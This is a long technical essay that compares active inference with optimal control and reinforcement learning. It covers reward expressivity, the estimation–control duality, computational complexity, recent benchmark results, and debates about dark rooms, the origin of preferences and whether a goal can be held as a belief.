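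These results don't favour expectations over costs. A preference prior that scores each step by its expected surprise is a Markov reward, so it fails at the same tasks. A prior over whole paths could make the four straight paths on the grid much more probable than the rest, but its negative logarithm is a cost on whole paths. Abel and colleagues exclude such costs from their analysis, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning from them may not be practical. A simpler solution is to add the agent's first direction to its state and reward it for repeating that direction.

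Skalse and Abate set a stricter test, in which the reward has to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. They argue that this matters because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. Under this test, a designer can combine several goals only as a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, no Markov reward can express a rule such as "maximise the second goal once the first is good enough". Markov rewards also can't express the usual forms of risk aversion across all possible paths, at least with the usual discount factors. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much reward the agent has already received, and a Markov reward doesn't depend on that total.

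The KL term does not help with risk aversion. One of their examples compares a certain reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. If preferred probabilities are proportional to $e^r$, the gamble's expected surprise is already lower by 0.5, and its entropy lowers the KL divergence by another 0.693.

Skalse and Abate's last class of tasks concerns what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. In any given environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward for this by listing the states from which the agent can return, but no single reward works in every environment. A preference prior over outcomes has the same problem, because an agent that can go back may never do so, and its observations then won't show that it could have.

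## Whether the inference problem is easier than the control problem

Optimal control starts from a desired result and works back to the forces that would produce it. Pio-Lopez, Nizard and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and robot control*, call this a "difficult inverse problem" and say that active inference avoids it by starting from the causes of movement. They also repeat co-author Friston's warning that there is no free lunch, and add that the work moves into the generative model. That could still be less work than solving the inverse problem.

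### Two calculations with the same equations

In linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, the work is exactly the same. Suppose a quantity $x$ takes a random step of variance 1 every second, and an agent gets a reading of it whose noise also has variance 1. If $P_t$ is the variance of the agent's prediction just before a reading, the variance before the next reading is

$$P_{t+1} = 1 + \frac{P_t}{P_t+1}$$

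Now suppose a controller can change $x$ by any amount $u$ every second and pays $x^2+u^2$ each time. If its cost-to-go next second is $S_{t+1}x^2$, choosing the best $u$ makes its cost-to-go now $S_tx^2$, with

$$S_t = 1+\frac{S_{t+1}}{S_{t+1}+1}$$

Starting from 1, both formulas give 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on, approaching 1.618. The filter's sequence runs forward in time from its first reading, and the controller's runs backward from its last second. The filter corrects its estimate by a fraction $P/(P+1)$ of the difference between reading and prediction, while the controller removes a fraction $S/(S+1)$ of $x$. These fractions are also the same, starting with 0.5, 0.6 and 0.615.

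Rudolf Kalman discovered this duality between estimation and control in 1960. According to Todorov's *Parallels between sensory and motor information processing*, it does not extend beyond the linear-quadratic case. One sign of this limit is that the duality matches the steepness of the cost-to-go with the variance of the estimate. Under the exponential formula that turns costs into probabilities, a steep cost gives a narrow distribution, so steepness should match precision, the inverse of variance.

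Todorov describes another duality, built on the exponential formula, that covers many nonlinear problems. His controller doesn't pick from a list of actions. It chooses the probabilities $u(x')$ of the next state directly. Left alone, the system would follow its passive dynamics $d(x'|x)$, and the controller pays the KL divergence between $u$ and $d$ for interfering, on top of a cost $q(x)$ for the state. The Bellman equation for the cost-to-go $v$ is then

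$$v(x) = q(x) + \min_u \sum_{x'} u(x')\Big[\ln\frac{u(x')}{d(x'|x)} + v(x')\Big]$$

The sum is smallest when $u(x')$ is proportional to $d(x'|x)\,e^{-v(x')}$. Putting this solution back in removes the minimisation, and writing $z=e^{-v}$ leaves

$$z(x) = e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'} d(x'|x)\,z(x')$$

which is linear in $z$. Todorov calls $z$ the desirability of a state.

For example, an object drifts along three squares in a row. From the middle square, it moves left or right with probability 0.25 each and otherwise stays. From either end, it moves to the middle with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays. The squares have costs of 3, 1 and 0, in order, at every time step, including the first and last.

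| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost $q$ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| $z$ with no moves left | 0.050 | 0.368 | 1 |
| $z$ with one move left | 0.010 | 0.164 | 0.684 |
| $z$ with two moves left | 0.004 | 0.094 | 0.424 |
| Cost-to-go with two moves left | 5.44 | 2.36 | 0.86 |

The value for square 2 with one move left is 0.368 × (0.25 × 0.050 + 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.164. With two moves left, the controller in square 2 moves to the three squares with probabilities 0.01, 0.32 and 0.67, instead of the passive 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

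An inference problem with no controller has the same solution. Suppose the object drifts and each moment counts as a success with probability $e^{-q}$, as in control as inference. From square 2, the probability of three successes in a row is 0.094. Given three successes, the object's first move took it to squares 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.01, 0.32 and 0.67. Statisticians compute such probabilities by passing a message backward from the last moment to the first. That message is $z$, and its negative logarithm is the value function.

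Assuming success usually makes an agent count on luck, but this optimism is harmless in Todorov's framework because the controller can set the transition probabilities. In the heating problem, the heater fails to warm a cold room one time in five. If those odds were passive dynamics, Todorov's controller could make success certain at a control cost of $\ln(1/0.8)$, or 0.22, but a real heater's failure rate can't be changed this way. The exact duality requires that control costs be calculated this way and that the controller only cause transitions that are possible under the passive dynamics. Todorov reports that problems outside this family don't seem to have exact duals, though they can often be approximated by problems inside it.

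Removing the minimisation makes the problem easier to solve. But the linear equation must still be solved for a value at every state, and an arm with seven joints, each with ten positions and ten speeds, has $10^{14}$ states. Moreover, the simplification comes from restricting the control problem, so an engineer can use it without formulating the problem in terms of probability of success.

### The worst cases

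Complexity theory describes how computing time grows with the size of a problem. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of their size. NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly. PSPACE contains problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some power of their size, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that no fast general method exists for the hardest problems in NP, let alone the hardest in PSPACE.

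*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that finding the best policy is among the hardest problems in P when the agent can see the state. Researchers already knew that this problem was in P. The paper also showed that the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE when the agent has only partial observations of the state. In that case, even unlimited advance computation probably would not let the agent carry out the best policy with reasonable time and memory at each step.

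If the agent gets no observations, the problem drops to NP-complete. The task is then to find the best fixed sequence of actions, which is also what an active inference agent looks for when it scores plans, apart from the bonus for information. So scoring plans may well be easier than solving a POMDP, but it is a different problem, because the actions in a fixed plan cannot depend on what the agent observes. In the example of the card and the two doors, a fixed plan opens the same door whatever the card shows.

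Inference can be hard too. The generative models in this literature are Bayesian networks, in which the probabilities of each variable depend directly on only some of the others. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose fair coin flips determine whether each of 50 statements is true, and further variables compute whether a formula about them holds. A solution to the puzzle is a combination of true and false statements that makes the formula hold. The probability that it holds is the number of solutions divided by $2^{50}$, so anyone who can compute this probability can tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

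Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximation doesn't avoid the difficulty. A fast algorithm that always came within a small fixed margin of the right conditional probability could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Letting the algorithm use random numbers doesn't help, unless a widely held conjecture is false.

These results explain why restating a control problem as an inference problem can't remove its worst-case difficulty. Suppose a fast procedure could turn any POMDP into an inference problem whose answer gave the best action. A fast method for solving those inference problems would then also solve POMDPs quickly, so the inference problems must be at least as hard as the original control problems. If they are easier, the procedure either works for only some control problems or leaves out part of the original problem.

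*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* suggests how the inference and control problems fit together. It considers only POMDP policies that have a short description. Computing the expected reward of one such policy is as hard as any problem in PP, a complexity class between NP and PSPACE. Solving a PP problem means deciding whether more than half of a huge number of possibilities come out a certain way, which resembles the counting in Cooper's puzzle. Finding the best short policy is as hard as an NP search that can call a PP solver at every step. Planning in this setting is therefore a search with an inference-like calculation inside it, and the search is still necessary even if the whole process is called inference.

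More hopefully, Dagum and Luby found a fast randomised method of approximate inference in 1997 for networks without extreme probabilities. It needs a limit on how much the probability of any event can vary with its immediate causes. For the success events above, the largest probability divided by the smallest is $e$ raised to the range of the costs. That is about 20 for costs of 0, 1 and 3, and more than 10 trillion for costs of 0, 10 and 30. The ratio is infinite wherever something is impossible in one state and possible in another, such as a room being warm after an hour without heating. Huggins concludes that determinism works against tractable inference. Most people want a controller to have strong preferences and reliable actions, and both make the ratio larger.

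### Sparse goals

Todorov gives a further reason to doubt that control becomes easy when it is turned into inference. His example is a person who wants to grasp a coffee cup within a second. Treating this as inference means imagining that the second has passed and the fingers are around the cup, then working out which muscle activations must have led there. Ordinary perception has a stream of measurements to work from, but this problem has only one imaginary measurement at the end, which is incomplete because many arm postures would count as a grasp. Inferring a whole second of movement from that measurement is like making a long-range forecast backwards in time.

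Todorov argues that control is harder than perception in time because goals are sparse. This difficulty is partly offset because a person reaching for a cup can be sloppy early in the movement and correct it later. In space, perception may be harder, since it may have to estimate things that have nothing to do with the cup, such as the picture on the wall and the mountains outside the window. However, Todorov thinks that perception probably concentrates on what the current action needs.

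Sparse goals are especially bad for sampling methods. On a longer row of squares, the drifting object might succeed only by moving right 20 times in a row. If each move goes right with probability 0.25, a program that simulates the drift and keeps the successful runs will keep about one in 1.1 trillion. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, identify probabilities close to zero as a problem for such simulation methods. Computing the backward message gives the answer immediately, but only because the row has so few squares.

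A designer can make the problem much easier by specifying a goal for every moment. Todorov points out that control then becomes tracking a given path, which accounts for only a small fraction of natural behaviour. Pio-Lopez and colleagues made their robot's problem easier in a similar way. Their agent believes that each joint will keep turning to line up the part of the arm it supports with the target. A second belief, about the shoulder and elbow, gets the arm out of awkward positions such as full extension. They wrote these beliefs as a conventional feedback controller with six hand-chosen settings. They are right that the robot had no optimal control problem to solve, because they had already specified how it should move.

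### What the change buys and what it costs

Pio-Lopez and colleagues accept that inference is hard in general and say that variational approximation makes it tractable. Their agent summarises each belief by its mean and improves the mean step by step. Control engineers use similar approximations, so the useful comparison is between one approximation and another. Todorov, for example, pairs the extended Kalman filter, which treats a nonlinear system as linear near the current estimate, with control methods that do the same near the current path.

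One attraction of inference is message passing, in which each part of the model exchanges short summaries with its neighbours and no part has to handle the whole problem. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* uses the same message-passing rule to estimate the state and to plan. The rule is exact when the model has no loops and approximate otherwise. Because every calculation is local, the paper could implement one of the hardest, predicting the next state of the car on the hill, with simulated spiking neurons. Todorov adds that the duality lets control borrow sampling methods from statistics, which suit parallel hardware and will eventually find the right answer, though they may take a very long time.

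The same algorithm can then serve perception and action. Todorov joins the two networks into one, with real measurements in the past and imaginary ones in the future. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) bases much of its engineering case on such a design, arguing that a single free-energy objective for perception, control and learning reduces the need for makeshift interfaces between separate parts. It accepts that classical designs work well in stable, narrowly defined settings. Todorov's controller, however, acts as though it were certain of the present state, so it would have no reason to look at the card before choosing a door unless the designer added the agent's uncertainty to the state.

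The agent also needs no separate inverse model. Instead, as Pio-Lopez and colleagues explain, it inverts its forward model during inference, which still takes computation. An engineer who trains an inverse model does much of that computation in advance, whereas an active inference agent does it while moving. Active inference adapts more easily when the arm picks up a tool, but a trained inverse model is quicker when nothing changes.

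Approximate inference can get stuck on a worse plan. Suppose an agent makes two moves. Going right twice costs 0, going left twice costs 1, and one move each way costs 5. Given success, exact inference assigns right–right a probability of 0.72. Now suppose the agent uses an approximation that treats the two moves as independent, as the 2012 planning scheme treats different moments, and updates its belief about each move in turn. If it begins 90 per cent sure that the second move will go left, it infers that the first should go left too, which makes it surer of the second, until it is about 98 per cent sure of left for both. If it begins with even odds, it finds right–right. Bellman's recursion can't get stuck this way because it works out the best second move for each possible first move, but engineers' local methods can get stuck in a similar way.

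Agents that score whole plans have to list them, and a ten-step plan with three possible actions at each step can take 59,049 forms. Kouw, Nisslbeck and Nuijten (2025), in *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent*, avoid the list by passing predictions forward and backward through the planning period. These messages create an intermediate goal for each step, so the agent only has to solve one-step problems. The method relies on several approximations because they found the exact joint prediction over several steps too difficult to compute.

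The hardest part is often building the generative model. Priorelli and Stoianov, who favour active inference, write that deep hierarchical models have seen only limited development within it. For complex data, researchers still rely mainly on neural networks to supply the model. Most earlier agents that combined discrete decisions with continuous movement handled only static scenes. Priorelli and Stoianov's agent picks up a moving tool and reaches a moving ball with it, but they gave it a detailed model of how the arm, the tool and the ball relate.

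### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Kouw and colleagues compared their agent with model-predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead by minimising a cost, acts, and then plans again. Both agents had to learn how a simulated robot responds to its controls while driving it to a point one unit away. Both used the same kind of model and planned three steps ahead. On average over ten trials of 1,000 seconds, the model-predictive controller arrived sooner, using full power throughout, but had trouble stopping on the target. The active inference agent began with very small movements, arrived later and ended up closer to the target.

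Kouw and colleagues attribute the better parking to a better model of the robot, which the agent learned by being cautious at first. That is plausible, but it isn't clear that the agent's reward for gaining information made it cautious. Its score also contains a penalty on the variance of its predictions, multiplied by the precision of the goal, which was a million. At these settings, the penalty far outweighs the reward for information. Minimising the expected squared distance from the target would have imposed the same kind of penalty. The rival controller minimised only the squared distance between its average prediction and the target, so it didn't account for uncertainty in its predictions.

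*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) reports success rates for a physical robot that handled balls and a lid. It compares the full system with two reduced versions and another method, GC-DP.

| Success rate (%) | Red ball | Blue ball | Opening lid | Closing lid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.4 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 70.7 |
| Without hierarchy | 41.4 | 51.4 | 75.0 | 58.3 | 51.2 |
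| Without abstract world model | 40.0 | 21.4 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 37.2 |
| GC-DP | 18.6 | 25.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 24.4 |

The overall lead is large, but success falls by about 20 points without the hierarchy and by more than 30 without the abstract world model. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the world model, which a planner with an ordinary cost function could also use. The lid figures are all multiples of one twelfth, so they may rest on only a dozen attempts each.

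The broadest test uses active inference within reinforcement learning. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) say in *Distributional Active Inference* that active inference had not yet brought major practical gains to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning. Their algorithm learns the whole distribution of future reward and groups similar states in a compressed representation. They tested it on 19 continuous-control tasks, including five that it had to solve from images. On the seven tasks with simulated soft robots, each repeated ten times, its average rank for learning speed was 1.5, compared with 2.0 for the same algorithm without active inference and 2.9 and 3.2 for two other reinforcement learning methods. Ranks don't show how large the differences in performance were.

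In a simpler experiment, Akgül and colleagues built a grid world in which the agent sees two coordinates, but everything relevant to the task depends on a single hidden one. As the distance to the goal grew, their agent kept reaching it while the other methods failed. When the world had no such hidden structure, the agent did no better than ordinary distributional reinforcement learning. The active inference component seems to help by compressing the state. It doesn't replace the cost function, since the agent has an explicit reward function, uses Bellman updates, and gets its preferred distribution by exponentiating the total reward.

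Results from such different tasks are hard to combine. *JAXbounce* (2026) attributes a gap in research on active inference with continuous states mainly to the lack of a common benchmark, and proposes a Pong-like game to fill that role. It argues that existing control benchmarks suit reinforcement learning and don't directly test planning under uncertainty or exploration to gain information. A benchmark designed around those abilities could favour active inference just as much. A fairer test would give both kinds of agent the same world model and computing time, and run them on both kinds of task.

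## Where the expectations come from, and whether the homunculus is gone

A benchmark can compare two agents' progress only towards a goal that is already given. In most of the simulations so far, a designer supplied that goal, either as a cost or as a prior. Animals have no designer, so a theory of their behaviour should explain where their costs or expectations come from. Friston and colleagues think that active inference can explain this and that optimal control avoids the question.

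### Two charges against cost functions

A homunculus is an imaginary person inside the head who does what a theory was supposed to explain. Suppose a theorist says that a monkey eats because its brain assigns a high cost to hunger. Signals from an empty stomach don't arrive labelled as bad, so something in the brain has to rate them. If whatever rates them must already know that starvation would harm the monkey, it is a homunculus, and the theorist still hasn't explained the monkey's good sense.

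The charge of tautology in *What is value* is that theorists define optimal behaviour and value in terms of each other. Friston and colleagues add that theorists who start from a value function tend not to ask where it came from. For example, they doubt that anyone could easily specify a reward function that explains why someone is reading their paper. They suggest instead that the reader expects reading to reduce uncertainty about what comes next.

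The tautology charge is fair against a modeller who picks the cost after seeing the movement, but not against value functions in general, because Bellman's equation derives value from costs and transition probabilities, neither of which refers to what the agent does. A scientist who gave the heating agent costs of 3 and 1 would predict that it heats a warm room when two more hours follow, and that prediction could be wrong. The example of the reader isn't much help to Friston and colleagues. Reading a telephone directory would reduce uncertainty about thousands of numbers, but hardly anyone reads one, so the explanation must also specify which uncertainties people care about.

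### Priors from learning and natural selection

Friston and colleagues answer both charges by treating the agent's priors as products of inference. Higher levels of the generative model set the priors for lower ones, and several processes adjust the model at different speeds. Brain activity fits beliefs to present sensations. Changes in synaptic strength fit the model's parameters more slowly, and the loss of synapses changes its structure more slowly still. Over generations, natural selection may act on whole models, much as a statistician chooses between models by comparing how well they predict the data. All these processes are supposed to maximise the time-averaged evidence for the model.

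On this account, an animal prefers the states it expects, and it expects the states typical of its kind. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of innate priors that animals could have acquired through natural selection. Other priors come from an individual's experience.

The comparison between selection and statistics has a precise form. If $p_i$ is the share of variant $i$ in a population that reproduces by copying, and $w_i$ is the average number of surviving offspring it leaves, its share in the next generation is

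$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,w_i}{\sum_j p_j\,w_j}$$

Bayes' rule for comparing models has the same form, with a model's prior probability in place of $p_i$ and its evidence in place of $w_i$. If three equally common variants leave 1, 2 and 3 offspring per individual, they will make up a sixth, a third and a half of the next generation. If three models with equal prior probabilities assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to the data, their posterior probabilities will be the same three fractions.

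But offspring and evidence can have the same form without being the same quantity. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, mention that some researchers equate fitness with negative free energy, and sum up the principle as the advice to avoid surprises and last longer. Pacific salmon don't fit this advice easily, because they swim up a river, spawn and die, when they might well live longer at sea. A defender can reasonably reply that selection has given salmon a model under which they expect to be in the river. But then salmon have this expectation because it led to more offspring, and their low surprise in the river merely follows from the expectation.

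### Evolving a cost function

The formula for selection holds whatever the variants inherit. Suppose that birds inherit a cost function and differ in how much weight they give to hunger compared with the risk of meeting a hawk. Birds that give hunger too little weight starve, those that give it too much get caught while feeding, and those in between leave the most offspring. After enough generations, most birds have a sensible cost function without needing a designer who knew what was good for them.

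The story works equally well if the birds inherit a prior against having an empty stomach. Where costs and preferences translate exactly into each other, birds with the cost and birds with the prior would behave identically, and selection could favour one group only through something like a difference in the energy their brains use. Learning gives no reason to prefer expectations either, since a child who learns from its parents to value honesty may have acquired a preference prior or a reward.

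So neither theory needs a homunculus to explain an animal's goals, and both get rid of it in the same way. Friston's complaint is fair against theorists who never ask where costs come from, but the answer he gives for priors can also be given for costs. Machines are different, even if their priors evolved in a simulation. *Self-Concern Across Scales* notes that fitness may be regarded as an inverse cost function, and that in simulated evolution the designers choose how to score it, so a robot's goals would still come from a person.

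### The dark room

An agent could seemingly minimise surprise by finding a dark, silent room and staying there. Friston and his co-authors heard this objection early on. *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes them as saying that friends and colleagues always respond to the theory this way.

The standard reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the long-term unpredictability of an agent's states from their long-term surprise under its model. Suppose an agent's model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 and each of five daytime scenes 0.19. An hour in the dark has a surprise of 3.00, and an hour of any daytime scene 1.66. The agent should therefore leave the perfectly predictable dark room for a street where the daytime scenes change at random.

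Whether an animal avoids dark rooms should then depend on what kind of animal it is. Friston, Thornton and Clark point out that some animals have evolved to live in caves. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, humans don't expect to be in a dark room "for long periods", though a bat might.

The qualification about long periods matters, because people do spend about a third of their lives asleep in dark rooms. Suppose a person sleeps for 8 hours a day, works for 7, spends 4 with family, 3 on chores and 2 eating, and their model gives each activity a probability equal to its typical share of the day. Lying in bed is then the least surprising thing they can do in any hour, with a surprise of 1.10 compared with an average of 1.49 for a normal day, so an agent that sought only its most typical state would stay in bed.

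The model therefore has to include expectations about sequences. If it gives a ninth hour in bed a probability of only 0.05, staying there has a surprise of 3.00, and the person gets up. Friston, Thornton and Clark mean something like this when they say that an agent's model must wander from state to state. This solves the problem, but it makes the expectations much more elaborate than "states typical of its kind", and we need an account of how they became so.

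Hunger wouldn't get the agent out of the room without such an expectation. As the philosopher Colin Klein remarks, a person lying in the dark can easily predict that they will get hungrier and then die. They will be surprised by this only if their model predicts that they get fed.

### What the reply concedes

Thornton presses the objection in his paper with Friston and Clark, which is written as a conversation. He imagines going to a football match and finding the players running around the edge of the pitch. If he decides he is at an athletics meeting instead, he is no longer surprised. The surprise of an event depends on the agent's model, so it seems circular to say that agents acquire their models by reducing surprise. If the theory allows an agent any model, any behaviour can count as avoiding surprise, but if it allows only the raw frequencies of sensations, it implies that the agent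 should stay in a dark room.

Friston replies that an agent can compare how surprising its sensations are under different models and keep the best one. That would help it recognise an athletics meeting. But a starving animal's sensations are unsurprising under a model that predicts starvation, so the comparison doesn't explain why animals expect to be fed. Friston turns to evolution to explain this, and he accepts that his account is circular, writing that "the tautology here is deliberate". He compares it to the tautology that animals exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist, and says that the free-energy principle describes living things but is not a mechanism that produces them.

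This is an odd defence for a theory that was supposed to free the study of behaviour from tautology. A similar tautology in evolutionary biology is tolerable because biologists can measure a trait, such as the length of a bird's beak, and use it to predict which birds will survive a drought. Active inference likewise needs a way to find out what an animal expects without inferring it from what the animal does.

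Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), compare the reply to B. F. Skinner's defence of behaviourism. Skinner held that reinforcement explains behaviour, and when Noam Chomsky asked why people talk to themselves with nobody to reward them, Skinner said that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky answered that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain anything. Sun and Firestone see the same dilemma for self-prediction. Perhaps people don't predict how long they will linger in rooms. If they do, a theorist can explain dancing by a prediction that one won't stay still, and charity by a prediction that one will do good deeds.

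In their reply, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), say that the usual explanations are no better, since people who say that we give to charity because we want to be charitable are also going round in a circle. They argue that predictions can be optimistic, as when a body in a famine goes on expecting adequate blood sugar, and that this optimism gets agents out of dark corners. (*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which accepts the standard reply, objects to the word. An agent that seeks out dark rooms would be "optimistic" in the same sense.)

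Van de Cruys and colleagues also claim that their theory is highly testable, because once a researcher has described an organism and its surroundings, and so supplied its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This is a large concession, because it makes the initial expectations an input to the theory. A control theorist could take initial costs as the input instead and make the same claim.

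They do say more about where later goals come from. Repeating an action can strengthen an expectation until it becomes a habit, and people adopt expectations from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, expectations from an ideology temporarily outweigh those about the body. Researchers could test these claims by manipulating what people repeat or whom they learn from. Such tests would help explain how goals form, but they might not show whether people store them as expectations or as rewards.

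Another reply relies on curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent that minimises expected free energy will leave a dark room to gather information. This is true as long as its model predicts that there is something to learn outside. But information gain explains leaving a boring room better than it explains going to the kitchen. Sun and Firestone also doubt that learning accounts for everything people do, such as riding rollercoasters or reading poetry.

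Klein is more pessimistic about the whole debate. *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) argues that the free-energy principle might avoid the dark-room problem only as a highly idealised model that is literally false. In a later comment, Klein adds that a theory can fit behaviour without explaining how it comes about, because real brains have tight limits on space, speed and energy. This concern applies to theories that use cost functions as well as to those that use expectations.

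### Preferences by hand, from experts and from experience

Most working models don't explain where the preferences come from, because the modeller writes them. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say that active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do, and that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how the preferences should be specified. They cite two exceptions.

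Shin, Kim and Hwang study how an agent can learn preferences from experts. An agent that learns preferences this way doesn't need a designer to write them out, but its goals still come from someone who already has them. Reinforcement learning has similar methods, which infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Shin and colleagues even describe their method in the paper's title as "Designing a Reward with Active Inference".

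The other is work by Sajid and colleagues on learning preferences from experience, in which the agent has a Dirichlet prior over its own preferences. In the simplest form, the agent keeps a count for each outcome, and an outcome's preferred probability is its share of the total. Suppose an agent starts with a count of 1 each for a warm and a cold room, then spends eight hours in the cold and two in the warm, adding one count per hour. The counts are now 9 for cold and 3 for warm, so it prefers a cold room with probability 0.75. Learning of this kind could explain how an animal grows attached to its surroundings. By itself, it makes the agent prefer whatever has happened to it, good or bad, so something else has to steer its early experience toward good outcomes.

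### Soft goals, hard goals and goal shaping

Torresan and colleagues tested how much the choice of preferences matters. Their agents had to get from the top left corner of a three-by-three grid to the bottom right. They could see which square they were on, but had to learn what each action does, and they kept no record of their own actions. Each attempt had five time steps, which allowed four moves, so an agent had 256 plans to score. Only six reach the goal, each with two moves right and two moves down.

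The agents' preferences differed in two ways. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft one spreads it according to distance from the goal. Agents with goal shaping have a different preference for each time step, and these preferences together trace a path to the goal. The other agents have one preference throughout. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 attempts.

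| | Hard preference | Soft preference |
|---|---|---|
| With goal shaping | All ten agents succeed from attempt 8 onward | Slower to learn, with some failures even after attempt 17 |
| Without goal shaping | Success drops around attempt 50, then recovers; at the goal 14.2% of the time | Success drops further around attempt 50, then recovers; at the goal 15% of the time |

The percentages in the bottom row are low because an agent can reach the goal only on the last of its five steps, so its maximum score is 20 per cent. They imply success in about 71 and 75 per cent of attempts. With ten agents of each kind, the difference is too small to draw much of a conclusion about hard and soft preferences.

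Torresan and colleagues trace the drop around attempt 50 to the risk term in expected free energy. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. The agent has a familiar plan, which it knows will reach the goal on the last step, and an unfamiliar one, which it thinks could leave it on any of the nine squares at every step. Lower totals are better.

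| Total over four moves | Familiar plan that reaches the goal | Unfamiliar plan |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, one fixed preference | 13.90 | 7.62 |
| Expected surprise, one fixed preference | 13.90 | 16.41 |
| Risk, with goal shaping | 0.33 | 7.62 |

With one fixed preference, the familiar plan has a higher risk than the unfamiliar one because the agent is certain it will be on the wrong square for three steps out of four. The unfamiliar plan's risk is lower only because the agent doesn't know where it leads. Goal shaping solves this by making each square along the chosen route the preferred one at the step when the agent is due to be there.

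An agent with an ordinary cost equal to the surprise would choose the familiar plan, as the middle row shows. The attraction of the unfamiliar plan is partly a defect, but it also leads agents to try plans they know little about and learn from the results. The agents in the experiment were partly protected from the defect because they counted an unfamiliar plan's poor fit with their observations against it. They also chose the action with the most support across all the plans instead of following the single most probable plan.

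The agents with goal shaping kept to one route, so they learned less about the grid than the agents without it, which eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents without goal shaping might cope better if something blocked a path, but they didn't test this.

They compare hard and soft preferences to sparse and dense rewards, and goal shaping to reward shaping, in which an engineer adds rewards for progress towards a distant goal. The comparison is good, but their goal shaping is stricter than reward shaping has to be. Suppose an engineer gives the agent one point for every step closer to the goal and takes one away for every step further from it. Any route from the start to the goal then earns four points, so the agent gets guidance that doesn't favour a particular route. A hard preference for each time step favours only one of the six routes. That makes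 the task much easier because the designer has already solved it.

### Where AXIOM gets its goals

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a more ambitious agent, which learns to play simple video games from pixels. It divides each image into objects, learns how they move and interact, and plans by predicting the results of different action sequences. The paper presents it as an alternative to deep reinforcement learning, and it uses no neural networks.

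The agent's goals come from the game, which sends it a reward at every step. AXIOM learns which situations and actions lead to reward, then scores each plan by the predicted log probability of reward and the information the plan should bring. Torresan and colleagues say that researchers commonly take this approach when they scale up active inference, including the reward among the agent's observations and marking high rewards as preferred. Somebody still has to decide what earns points, even though the agent's mathematics needs no separate reward channel.

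AXIOM's results on ten games, with 10,000 steps of play in each, suggest that its performance depends mostly on the reward. In some games it scored far higher than two deep reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3. In Hunt, its average total was 206, against 4 and 6. (The paper says that AXIOM matched or beat both systems in every game, but its average was lower than both in Cross and Drive.) Removing the information gain and leaving only the reward raised the average total in eight of the ten games, although often by less than the variation between runs. In Cross it rose from −68 to −7. In Bounce, however, it fell from 27 to 8, so seeking information does sometimes help.

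AXIOM's designers also built in assumptions, such as that objects move along simple paths and only occasionally affect one another. They acknowledge this and hope that future agents will discover such assumptions from data. Such an agent would learn how balls bounce, but the game would still determine that missing one is bad.

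## Whether a goal can be held as a belief

A player who expects to miss the next ball can still want to hit it, and try to. Strict versions of active inference have no separate states for believing and wanting, so they must describe the player with predictions alone. Several philosophers and psychologists think that predictions can't account for both what the player believes and what the player wants.

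### Direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it but the basket contains margarine, the man should change what is in the basket. If the detective's notes have butter on them, the detective should correct the notes. A belief is like the detective's notes because it should change to match the world, while a desire is like the list because the world should change to match it.

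Many philosophers follow David Hume in holding that action requires both a belief and a desire. On this view, someone who believes that the room is cold won't turn on the heater unless they also want the room to be warmer.

Free energy has no direction of fit of its own. In the one-joint reach, one of its terms is the squared gap between the arm's sensed position and the agent's belief about that position. Moving the belief towards the sensed position closes the gap as well as moving the arm towards the belief does, so the rest of the model determines the direction. At the start of the reach, the belief lies halfway between the arm and the target, so it is badly wrong about the arm and also falls short of the goal.

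### Objections to a single state

Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that a prediction strong enough to act as a desire can't also follow the evidence. Precision is zero-sum in these models, so the more weight the brain gives to a prediction, the less it gives to signals that contradict it. In active inference, the agent therefore discounts its senses while it moves. But people can correct a reach when something unexpectedly disturbs it, which is hard to explain if they have stopped monitoring the hand.

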